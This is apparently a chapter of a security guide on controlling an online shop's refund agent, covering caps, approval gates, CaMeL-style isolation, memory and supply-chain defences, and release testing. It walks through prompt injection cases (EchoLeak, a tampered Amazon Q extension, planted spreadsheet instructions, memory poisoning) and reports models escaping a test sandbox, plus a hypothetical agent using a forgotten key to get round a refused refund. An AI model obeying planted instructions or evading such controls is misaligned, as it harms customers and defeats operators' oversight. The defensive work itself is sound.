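### Hooks and the Agent Control Standard

A gateway works well for a payment service, which the shop reaches over a network. For actions inside the platform that runs the agent, the developer needs a hook, a point where the platform pauses and lets other software intervene. Madatha describes such hooks in the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Each platform has its own hooks, so a team that switches platforms may have to rewrite its checks.

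The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to fix this. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how platforms expose hooks and how policies work through them, so that a team can use the same policy on different platforms. The design pairs the agent with a "guardian agent" that applies the policy. For a refund, the platform would pause before the tool call, send the guardian the details, and act on one of three answers:

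- **Allow:** a $45 refund on the customer's own order goes ahead unchanged.
- **Change:** the policy removes an unnecessary field, such as the customer's phone number, before the call goes out.
- **Block:** a refund on someone else's order never reaches the payment service.

Changing a tool call needs more care than blocking it. If the policy reduces a $540 refund to $200 without notifying the agent, the agent may tell the hotel that it has refunded $540. The platform should return the changed values to the model with the result. For amounts, blocking the call and giving the reason is simpler.

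The term "guardian agent" doesn't specify whether a language model does the checking. Madatha argues that a non-deterministic component, one that may respond differently to the same input, cannot reliably control another. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a second model might notice that a photo shows a toaster instead of a kettle. But the shop can't calculate a maximum loss from a model's judgement, so it should use any such model in addition to fixed rules.

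The standard is also new. A July 2026 copy of the project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, describes version 0.1 as a public preview. The roadmap schedules support for blocking and changing calls in MCP and the agent-to-agent protocol A2A for version 3. A team that uses hooks now should test what its own platform does. One good test is to switch off the policy software and check that a refund request fails. This behavior is safer, but it means that an outage in the policy software stops all refunds.

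### How much the agent can lose

A policy check that approves each refund correctly by its own rules can still approve far too many of them. If the agent can pay $200 per refund and make 10 refunds an hour, its maximum loss in a day is:

$200 × 10 × 24 = $48,000

A cap of $2,000 a day reduces the possible loss by a factor of 24. The agent could use up the cap in an hour, but could then issue no more refunds until the next day. This holds whatever the model does, because the payment service tracks the total and refuses any refund that would exceed the cap.

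The difference grows when nobody is watching. For example, if something goes wrong when the staff leave at 18:00 on Friday and they find out at 09:00 on Monday, the problem has gone unnoticed for 63 hours.

| Limits at the payment service | Maximum loss in 24 hours | Maximum loss over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per refund | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Also 10 refunds an hour | $48,000 | $126,000 |
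| Also $2,000 in any 24 hours | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The words "in any 24 hours" matter because if the cap reset at midnight, the agent could pay $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. The weekend would then count as four calendar days, so the maximum loss would be $8,000.

The calculation also assumes that the whole shop shares one count. Three copies of the agent with separate caps could pay $6,000 a day. The payment service must reserve the money before it pays, or two refunds that arrive together could both use the last $200. The cap covers only refunds, so store vouchers, free replacements and leaked customer data need limits of their own.

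The working draft requires spending limits at Level 1 and, at Level 2, a running total that stops a chain of requests when the total reaches the threshold. This would not limit the combined spending from fifty emails that each start a new chain, so the shop still needs the daily cap.

A tester makes ten refunds of $200 on ten test orders and then requests a refund of one more cent, which must fail. In a second run, the tester refunds $1,800 and then sends two $200 requests at the same moment, exactly one of which must succeed.

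If the shop normally refunds about 25 kettles a day, it pays out $1,125, which is $875 below a $2,000 cap. After a lorry accident that cracks 60 kettles, the agent could refund only 44 of them, and the other customers would have to wait for staff. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose to delay everyone else's refunds. The shop can recover from either delay more easily than from losing $126,000 over a weekend.

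### Human approval and approval fatigue

The hotel's $540 is above the agent's limit, so an employee must approve it. Exploitation of human trust (ASI09) can happen here. The agent may write that it has "checked all 21 damaged kettles against the spreadsheet", and a busy employee may see no reason to count again.

People also stop reading requests when they see too many. This is called approval fatigue, or consent fatigue in NIST's terms, and NIST compares it to an attack on login systems. An attacker with a stolen password sends the owner one login prompt after another until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. Users can develop the same habit without any attacker if an agent constantly asks for permission. At 10 refunds an hour, an employee would see 80 requests in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them fine.

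AWS recommends sorting actions by risk and sending only the riskier ones to a person. The shop's $200 threshold is a crude way to do this. AWS also warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its sources or the possible consequences. This advice is in some tension with ASI09, because the agent's reasoning may be what misleads the reviewer. The approval screen should therefore get its facts from the shop's records and show them separately from the agent's explanation. For the hotel, it would show the original spreadsheet, the price per kettle, any earlier refunds and the card that paid.

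The approval must also apply to exactly what the person saw. Besides the full display, expiry and single use mentioned earlier, the working draft requires a cryptographic link between the approval and the details of the action. The shop could do this as follows:

1. The approval software creates a record with the order number, the amount of $540, the card, a unique number and an expiry time 30 minutes away.
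2. The employee checks the record and approves it, and the software signs it. Any later change to the record would make the signature invalid.
3. The payment gateway compares the signed record with the refund call that actually arrives. If they match and nobody has used the approval before, it releases $540 for this one refund.

In this version, the employee has to trust the shop's software to sign only what they approved. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes that approvers sign with their own keys. That seems excessive for a kettle transaction but may suit large bank transfers.

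The gateway must check the order again at the moment of payment. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the identities of software and AI agents, points out that a request can change between approval and execution. A colleague might refund four of the kettles by phone while the approval waits in a queue, and the hotel would then get $180 too much.

NHIMG recommends testing the gate by attempting a blocked action, confirming that the agent cannot proceed, and checking the log. For the shop, a tester would first request the $540 with no approval. The tester would then approve $540 and try requesting $541, changing the card, using the approval twice, and using it after it expires. The gateway must refuse all of these except the first use of the valid approval.

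These tests confirm that the gate works, but they don't measure whether staff are paying attention. To check that, the shop could occasionally insert fake requests with obvious errors, such as 21 kettles where the spreadsheet lists 12, and record how often staff reject them. If staff approve most of the fakes, their approval provides little protection, and the shop should send them fewer requests or improve the screen.

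Approval takes time, and the hotel may wait until morning for its money. AWS advises setting time limits and naming someone else to decide when the usual reviewer is away. In a comment to NIST, Spruce Systems (2026) objects that requiring a new connection involving a person for every agent interaction creates "unnecessary overhead". It prefers that software grant agents specific capabilities for purposes a person can understand. This makes sense for a $45 refund under a daily cap. For $540 based on a spreadsheet that the agent may have miscounted, it seems reasonable to have someone spend a minute reviewing the request.

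Some agents can also ask people for information during a task, through an MCP feature called elicitation. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask someone for their password and then act as that person. The shop should tell its staff that the agent will never ask for a password, and block any form that asks for one.

### What NIST proposes for agent identity

Most parts of this design already exist, and NIST's 2026 work is largely about how to combine them. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. It came out on 5 February and was open for comment until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

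NIST asked in the paper how organisations should identify agents, what information an identity should include, and whether it should be fixed or depend on the task. In the shop's design, the agent keeps one identity, so that staff can follow its behaviour in the logs over months, but receives a new access token for each task.

The August post contains NIST's clearest advice so far and recommends building on established standards. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post on agent identity, followed on 27 October. Developers can use all of this as guidance, but none of it binds private companies.

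Some in the industry also favour existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies OAuth 2.0 and related work to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Several readers who commented on NIST's August post were less satisfied. One argued that an agent can drift from what its user authorised as it changes tools or hands work to other agents, even when every identity and permission is valid. Making a new access decision on each call helps, but only if the policy software has enough information to recognise the drift.

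WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that NIST treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry the original authorisation along the chain and narrow it at each step. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, though later work may cover them. For now, the shop should give the courier's agent no access to the refund function and treat its messages only as information to check.

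## Requirements for untrusted content, memory and third-party components

A daily cap limits how much a fooled agent can refund, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing one customer's address to another, so the shop also has to control what reaches the model. Four entries on the OWASP agent list describe how attacks can reach it: goal hijacking (ASI01), supply-chain compromise (ASI04), memory and context poisoning (ASI06) and insecure communication between agents (ASI07).

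### From a planted instruction to an action

At the shop, a goal hijack could start with the hotel that bought 40 kettles:

1. An attacker who has broken into the hotel's email account hides an instruction in the spreadsheet of cracked kettles.
2. The shop's program adds the spreadsheet to the text that the model processes.
3. The model outputs two tool calls that serve the attacker: a search for other customers' orders, and an email containing the results.
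4. The software runs both calls, because the agent has permission to search orders and to send email.

OWASP's entry, as quoted by the identity-software vendor Descope, recommends least privilege and human approval for any change of goal. Both measures apply at step 4, later than the defences below.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore planted instructions | Nothing firm, though fewer attacks succeed | New wording, repeated attempts, more capable attackers |
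| Filter the input | Nothing firm, though it catches text like the attacks it was built for | Rewording, and honest customers whose emails look like attacks |
| Mark which text came from outside | The model receives the marking | The model may follow the marked text anyway |
| Keep outside text away from the choice of actions | Outside text cannot add an action or send data where the policy forbids it, if the labels and policy are right | False values, wrong labels, and tasks that consist of following the text |

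The shop could require that outside text cannot add a tool call to the shop's plan for handling a refund. To test this, a tester replaces the model that reads the spreadsheet with a script that outputs whatever an attacker would want, including a search for other customers' orders. The software must reject the search but still accept a legitimate count of 12 cracked kettles. "The agent resists prompt injection" would be a poor requirement, since a pass covers only the attacks that the tester thought of.

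Like the test that sends requests straight to the payment service, this one assumes that the model has already gone wrong. Training, filtering and marking cannot pass it on their own, and the shop can only measure how often they fail.

### Training, filtering and marking under attack

Many defences have looked strong until attackers adapted to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who knew how each defence worked succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and more than 95% of the time against spotlighting, a way of marking outside text.

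The filters had a similar problem. One detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another set. After a trivial change to the attacks, it missed all of them. An attacker can also inject instructions into a filter that uses a language model.

Those results are mostly about older defences, and the best models have improved a lot since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from GraySwan Arena, a public prompt injection competition, succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant that prompt injection was solved.

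The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary task with tools. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool returns a result containing planted text. The attack succeeds if the agent then records someone's vital signs in an unrelated health tool, with almost exactly the values the attacker chose. The researchers deliberately made the planted requests harmless. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, and a tester would learn little from that refusal about whether the model can ignore instructions from the wrong source.

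The attacker was a swarm of AI agents, with several teams working in parallel from different starting strategies. An agent would try some wording, see its score and the target's response, and post notes for the others. The swarm could reliably trick models that had looked robust on public tests, and every model's resistance fell significantly as the attacking agents became more capable. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were especially easy to trick.

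In some ways, the experiment made attacks easier than they would be through the shop's inbox. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, and the attacker got a score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing the shop would not get. But a stranger who can rent the same model can test attacks in private and send only the one that works.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker's success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the exact figures are out of date, but the rise is still a warning for any business that accepts unlimited email.

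Training and filtering are therefore useful for reducing the number of incidents, but the shop shouldn't rely on either alone to control whether customer data leaves its systems.

### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known design that separates data from control. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it, traces the idea to Simon Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted content. CaMeL adds tags that record where each value came from and who may read it.

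CaMeL normally treats the user's request as trusted. The shop can't do that with an email from a stranger, so it would have to supply the trusted request itself. For the hotel's kettles, the process would be roughly this:

1. The shop gives a planning model a fixed task: find the order number and the count of damaged items, look up the price, and request a refund to the card that paid. The planning model writes a short program for the task and never receives the email.
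2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the email and the spreadsheet. It returns the order number 5102 and the count 12.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, stores both values with a tag showing that they came from the customer.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the shop's policy. The policy might allow a customer's values to set the size of a refund but never the recipient of an email.

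A planted instruction can reach the quarantined model and change its answer. It can't add a search for other customers' orders, because the program contains no such step, but it can change the count from 12 to 40. The shop would then consider a refund of $1,800 instead of $540, so the approval step and the cap are still needed.

The tags and the policy matter as much as the two models. *CaMeLoT* notes that isolation alone may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 when policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed.

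CaMeL did better in its original evaluation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so an email that cost 10 cents to process would cost about 28 cents. The shop might accept the higher cost for refunds but not for questions about opening hours.

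How much usefulness a team loses probably depends on how closely the policy fits the job. It also depends on documentation, because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that reasonable performance required describing the format of every tool's results in advance, and calls this a modest, one-time task.

The separation fails completely for some tasks. In the rerun without policy checks, an agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. It wrote a loop that turned each instruction into a tool call, which gave the file's author control again. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems failed on much the same few cases, and suggests that these cases show a limit of the whole approach. The shop would have the same problem if its trusted task were "do what the customer asks", whereas "process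 a refund request" is much safer.

A team can use simpler designs without building an interpreter:

- **A fixed menu.** The model sorts each email into one of five categories, such as refund or delivery question, and ordinary code does the rest. Planted text can cause a wrong choice but can't create a sixth option.
- **A plan made in advance.** The agent commits to its list of tool calls before it receives outside content. The content can still affect the values in those calls.
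- **One item at a time.** A separate model call handles each document and returns only a number or a yes or no, so a planted instruction in one document can't affect the others.

Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and check its tool calls from outside, as the shop's gateway does. Progent, a research system that does this, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' evaluation. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested such systems against fixed sets of attacks, the same practice that made the earlier defences look strong. In their own test, Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack that adapted to Progent did no better, at 2.6%.

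This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handmade attack template. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that stronger, optimised attacks have not been tried and that the field has no standard way to run adaptive tests on these systems. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December 2026, might at least give testers a common vocabulary.

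The guarantee also depends on someone labelling the text correctly. If an employee pastes a stranger's message into a box meant for staff instructions, the software will treat it as trusted. FIDES, one of the systems Narisetty and colleagues examined, treats unlabelled text as trusted by default. The shop should instead make untrusted the default and test this by sending in text with no label.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak

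EchoLeak, the 2025 Copilot exploit that Chhabra and colleagues describe, shows why a control on outgoing data matters even when an agent has no payment tool. The victim didn't have to click anything, but Copilot did have to come across the email while doing its ordinary work. The sequence was:

1. An attacker sent an email with instructions for Copilot, worded to look like a normal message to the recipient. It got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.
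2. Later, the recipient asked Copilot a work question. Copilot searched the mailbox and other files for relevant material, and the email was among the results.
3. The model followed the instructions and put private information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The recipient's browser tried to load the image automatically, and the request carried the information out.

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

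Better filtering might have stopped that particular email, but a requirement on step 4 would have stopped the leak whatever the email said. The requirement is that Copilot's answers may not cause a browser to contact an address outside an approved list. The list needs care, because a trusted service that forwards requests elsewhere can still leak data. To check the rule, a tester puts a made-up code word in a private document, then makes the agent output an image address that contains the word and points to a test server. The server's log must stay empty, and a company logo from an approved address must still load.

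*C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the AISVS working draft, requires at Level 1 that a gate check each proposed action against fixed rules, including rules on data handling, before the action runs. This would have helped prevent the leak only if the team had counted displaying an image as an action. CaMeL's tags, which record who may read a value, could also have blocked the leak, provided that the interpreter controlled the finished answer as well as the tool calls.

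Such a rule would make some of Copilot's legitimate features less convenient. For example, an answer could no longer show a chart hosted on a supplier's website. That inconvenience seems minor given that the assistant can search someone's entire mailbox.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

A note planted in March could enter the support agent's memory through a summary and do damage in June. Suppose the agent saves a summary after each conversation, and a customer's email claims that a manager has approved all of that customer's refunds. The model includes the claim in the summary, and in June it receives the claim again as part of the shop's own notes.

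Researchers have shown that attacks on an agent's memory are realistic. *AI Memory Poisoning*, from the vendor Vectorize, describes a demonstration in which Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, got a planted instruction into an agent's long-term memory through a session summary. Vectorize also reports that Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts to influence AI assistants' memory, across 31 companies, in 60 days. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) discusses MemoryTrap, a vulnerability Cisco's researchers found in the coding tool Claude Code that could turn a routine developer workflow into persistent prompt injection.

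PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* recommends several measures that work best together, including checking what the agent saves, separating memory by user, recording where entries came from and gradually removing unverified ones.

**Provenance** is a record of where a note came from. For the shop, each note would include the customer's identity, the date, the message or database record it came from, and whether an employee has confirmed it. Summaries mix sources, so a sensible rule is to give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source. A note based on both the order database and an email would be trusted only as much as the email.

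A checklist might require that no note from an outside message can help authorise a payment. A tester can check this by writing "approved for all refunds" directly into the test memory and requesting a refund that the policy forbids. The request must fail, but harmless notes, such as a customer's preference for evening deliveries, must still reach the agent.

**Separation between users** prevents one customer's notes from appearing in another's conversation. The software has to filter notes by customer before searching them. If it searches everyone's notes and then instructs the model to ignore the wrong ones, separation depends on the model following that instruction. A tester can check the filter by saving a made-up code word as one customer and trying to retrieve it as another. The working draft has a matching Level 2 requirement that the system prevent each agent from reading or changing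 another's memory. Strict separation also stops the agent from using a fact learned from one customer, such as a fault in a whole batch of kettles, to help the next. An employee can check such facts and add them to a shared store.

**Expiry** limits how long an unnoticed attack can stay in memory. If unconfirmed notes disappear after 30 days, the note from March is gone before June. The tester moves the test system's clock forward 31 days and checks that the note no longer comes up in a search. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* goes further and recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it. The shop may not need free-text memory, because its order database already holds every past refund.

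**Rollback** returns the memory to a state from before the attack. If an attacker planted a note on 3 March and the shop noticed on 10 June, restoring the copy from 2 March would also destroy more than three months of good notes. With provenance, the team can find the original email and delete the notes that came from it, along with anything the agent wrote using those notes. To check this, a tester plants a note, lets the agent build two summaries from it, and asks the team to remove it. The note's claim must be gone from both summaries and the search index. Rollback doesn't recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

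The documents that an agent searches need similar treatment. Chhabra and colleagues cite the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 83.3% of the agents tested were vulnerable to retrieval backdoors, meaning planted content that changes an agent's behaviour when a search returns it. A wrong sentence in the shop's returns manual could affect every customer, so only named employees should be able to edit the manual.

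### Components that change after approval

The shop's agent might use another company's MCP server to track parcels. An engineer reads the tool's description, finds nothing odd and approves it. Three months later, someone adds an instruction to the description to include the customer's full order history in every request. The program fetches the new description, the model follows it, and the agent sends the history to the server in what looks like a normal tracking request.

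DZone reports that in June 2026 Microsoft's security team described an attack in which the attacker changes what the model is told about a tool, so every call can stay within normal limits. According to DZone, the attack works because MCP clients check a tool when they first connect and never check it again.

A team can detect the change with a hash, a short string computed from a file or text. Changing even one word produces a different hash. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a "tool fingerprint", a hash of a tool's description and input format. The shop could have its program load a tool only when the tool's fingerprint matches the one an engineer approved. To check this, a tester changes one word of a tool's description on a test server and restarts the agent. The changed tool must stay unavailable until someone approves it, and the unchanged tools must load.

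An engineer must review the tool's description as text that the model will follow, checking for instructions about other tools, requests for data that the task doesn't need, and invisible characters. Reviewing every change takes time, and an engineer who has to review a supplier's spelling corrections every week will soon become careless.

A digital signature shows who published something and whether anyone has altered it since. *CTMS* (2026), a proposed standard for signing MCP tool descriptions, notes that MCP itself does not verify that a description is accurate or unchanged. Under the proposal, MCP clients would check the signature before the description reaches the model. But a dishonest supplier, or an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account, could still sign a harmful description.

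For code that runs on the shop's own machines, the team can also pin the version by naming an exact release and its hash instead of accepting the latest one. The working draft requires each tool package to pass a signature or checksum check before the software loads it. A pinned component doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it, so the team needs a quick route for urgent fixes as well as a slower one for ordinary updates.

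None of this works fully for a remote server, because its owner can change the code that handles the shop's requests while the description and its hash stay the same. The shop should keep a list of the MCP servers that the agent may contact, reject all others, and send each listed server only the data it needs, such as just the parcel number for parcel tracking. A tester adds an unlisted server to the agent's configuration and checks that the connection fails.

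To apply these checks, the team has to know what the agent is made of. SC Media reports that OWASP recommends parts inventories, known as SBOMs for software and AIBOMs for AI components. The shop's could start like this:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider and the exact version, where the provider offers one |
| Standing instructions and configuration files | The hash, the author and the person who approved the last change |
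| Tools and MCP servers | The supplier, the version or address, and the fingerprint of the description |
| Software packages | The version, the hash and the source |
| Other agents | The owner, the certificate and the data that each may receive |

Agent configuration files are easy to overlook. In a study of public repositories, Madatha found that 10.1% of these files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. In about three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. Copying is often harmless, but if someone discovers a malicious line in one file, teams with copies may not know they have it. If a team's inventory includes file hashes, it can search for the bad file in seconds.

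An inventory is useful only if it matches the running system. The tester compares the inventory with what the agent loads at startup, and any component that appears in only one of them is a failure.

### The tampered Amazon coding extension

In July 2025, an outsider inserted a malicious instruction into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension.

1. The attacker submitted a pull request, a proposed change, to a public AWS repository. According to AGAT Software, it contained a hidden prompt.
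2. An access token in AWS's build process had broader permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to get the change into the official code.
3. AWS published the code as version 1.84.0 of the extension, and users received it as a normal update.
4. The prompt told the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS said that an error in the attacker's code had prevented it from running. It withdrew the version and issued a clean one.

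The tampered version would have passed a signature check by users, because it came from AWS. Pinning would have protected anyone who stayed on the previous version for a week or two while others found the problem. The most direct remedy was for AWS to use a build token that couldn't change the source code and to require a second person's approval for every change to a release. A tester could check both by trying to add a harmless line to the code with the build token, and then trying to publish an unreviewed change.

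If the code had worked, limits on the user's side would also have mattered. An approval prompt inside the extension is weak protection because anyone who can change the extension can remove the prompt. A sandbox and a cloud credential that can't delete anything are stronger protections because they are outside the extension's control.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the incident as their example of tool misuse (ASI02), while AGAT Software places it under supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). Both categories fit, because the prompt got in through the supply chain and instructed the agent to misuse its tools. A team that used only OWASP's tool-misuse example might tighten its tool permissions and leave its build process unchanged.

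### Messages between agents

The courier's agent tells the shop's agent when a parcel is lost, and the shop then refunds the customer. An attacker could forge such a message, change the parcel number in a real one, or record a real one and send it again. If the shop issues a refund for each report, 20 copies of one message about a $45 kettle would cost it $900.

The usual remedies come from network security. AWS recommends mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. This protects the connection but not a message that passes through an intermediate system, so PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* adds a signature on each message and a nonce, a number that the receiver accepts only once. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* applies the same approach within a single system, to traffic between the model,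 its document search and its tools.

The working draft requires mutual authentication and a strict message format at Level 1. At Level 2, the signature or other integrity check must cover the whole message, the receiver must reject repeated messages, and the contents must make sense. For example, the shop can check its own records to catch a claim that a parcel went missing on Wednesday when the customer had signed for it on Tuesday.

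A tester sends one valid report of a lost parcel, which the shop's system must accept. It must reject each of the following:

- a report from a sender without the courier's certificate
- the valid report with one digit of the parcel number changed
- an exact copy of the valid report
- a new report with an extra field containing free text
- a correctly signed report about a parcel that the shop never sent

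These checks can't detect that an attacker has hijacked a courier's agent, since the agent's certificate and signatures are still genuine. The agent's messages therefore need the same treatment as a customer's email, including a tag that marks them as outside content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tests a multi-agent version of CaMeL that restricts what agents can pass to one another, rather than running CaMeL separately in each agent with no added limits on messages.

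The shop also has to find the right agent. Some systems look up other agents in a directory, where each has an "agent card" describing its identity and abilities. SC Media reports that attackers placed malicious agents in open directories in 2025 to intercept sensitive data. Signed cards make this harder if someone reliable controls who can register. A shop with one courier can avoid the directory by storing the courier's address and certificate in its own configuration.

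## Requirements for testing, logging, stopping and incident response

A false report of one lost parcel costs the shop a $45 refund, but the loss can grow much larger when agents pass the report along. In its agent list, OWASP calls such chains cascading failures (ASI08) and calls agents that depart from their purpose rogue agents (ASI10). Filters and permission checks can't rule out either, so a team also needs tests before release, records that let it reconstruct what happened, and a practised way to stop the agent.

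### Failures that spread and agents that nobody misled

Suppose the shop adds agents for stock, purchasing and mailing. The support agent processes three complaints about cracked kettles and wrongly records that the whole batch is faulty. The stock agent takes the kettles off sale, the purchasing agent orders 500 from another supplier, and the mailing agent offers $45 refunds to 2,000 customers, a total of $90,000. The three new agents each act correctly on the information they have, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

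The refund cap would slow the payments but wouldn't stop the purchase or the emails. A circuit breaker could stop both. It is ordinary software that counts events and, once the count passes a threshold, blocks further actions until a person resets it. The shop's breaker might trip when a single record leads to more than 20 emails or $1,000 of purchases. To count this way, the software has to attach the original record's identifier to every action that record leads to.

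To test the breaker, a tester enters "batch faulty" into the test system and checks the results. The test passes if no more than 20 emails go out, the purchase waits, and ordinary emails resume after an employee resets the breaker. A genuine product recall would also trip the breaker, and an attacker could trip it deliberately to delay the shop's work.

An agent can go rogue without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls the result a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes prompt injection because an attacker gives the instruction. For example, it would be a control incident if the support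 agent found a forgotten key and used it to finish a refund that the gateway had refused, but not if a planted email caused the same refund.

The agencies don't apply this distinction consistently. In its press statement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, which seems to include prompt injection. The shop should use one alarm for both, since an employee who sees strange refunds can't yet know the cause.

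In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious control incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The October practices therefore advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A shop with a much simpler agent may never have such an incident, but it should still put the stop control where the agent can't change it.

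### Turning an attack test into a release condition

"We attacked the agent and it held up" doesn't settle whether to release it. A release condition states in advance what the team will test and which result blocks the release. For planted instructions, the shop's could read:

1. The team tests the exact model, standing instructions and tools that will go live, and repeats the test when any of them changes.
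2. Someone who did not build the defences writes 300 different hostile emails.
3. An attack succeeds if the model requests a forbidden tool call, even if the gateway then blocks it.
4. Any success blocks the release until the team has fixed the cause and passed a test with new emails.
5. The agent must also handle at least 95 of 100 ordinary requests correctly.

The tester counts the model's forbidden calls before they reach the gateway, because a good gateway blocks those calls and can hide how easily the model is manipulated. The gateway has its own tests, which it fails if even one forbidden call gets through.

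How much do 300 clean attempts prove? If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p) and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts (k), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A 2% attack success rate is therefore not very reassuring for a business with a public inbox.

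| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |

If all n attempts fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. Statisticians usually report the 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate that would produce no successes in n attempts at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives a bound of about 3/n. For 300 failed attempts the bound is 1%, and at that rate the shop would still have a 39% chance that at least one of the next 50 hostile emails succeeds.

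To bring that chance below 5%, the shop would need a rate of about 0.1% per attempt, which would take about 2,900 clean attempts to show. Running them at 10 cents an email would cost $290, but writing 2,900 different attacks would cost far more.

Condition 4 requires new emails because a team could otherwise run the same test until it passed. An agent with a true rate of 1% passes a 300-email test about 5% of the time by luck. If the team ran the test ten times, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

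### Why adaptive attackers break the arithmetic

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each reply improves the next attempt, so the success rate rises.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. In the test of Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, the success rate after a hundred attempts would be 99%, but it was 63.0%. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack, while in others attacks almost never succeeded, even with more attempts. The shop should look at results for each scenario, because an average of 2% could mean that one refund scenario fails every time and 49 others never do.

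The 3/n bound assumes that tested and future attacks are drawn at random from the same large pool, but a real attacker picks whatever works best. Even if attacks were random, sending 30 emails ten times each would give the shop less information than sending 300 different emails. For a wording that nobody has tried, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 3/300, or 1%.

NIST showed how large this error can be in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It ran the AgentDojo benchmark on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. A team that relied on the 11% figure would have badly misjudged the agent. NIST also found that trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

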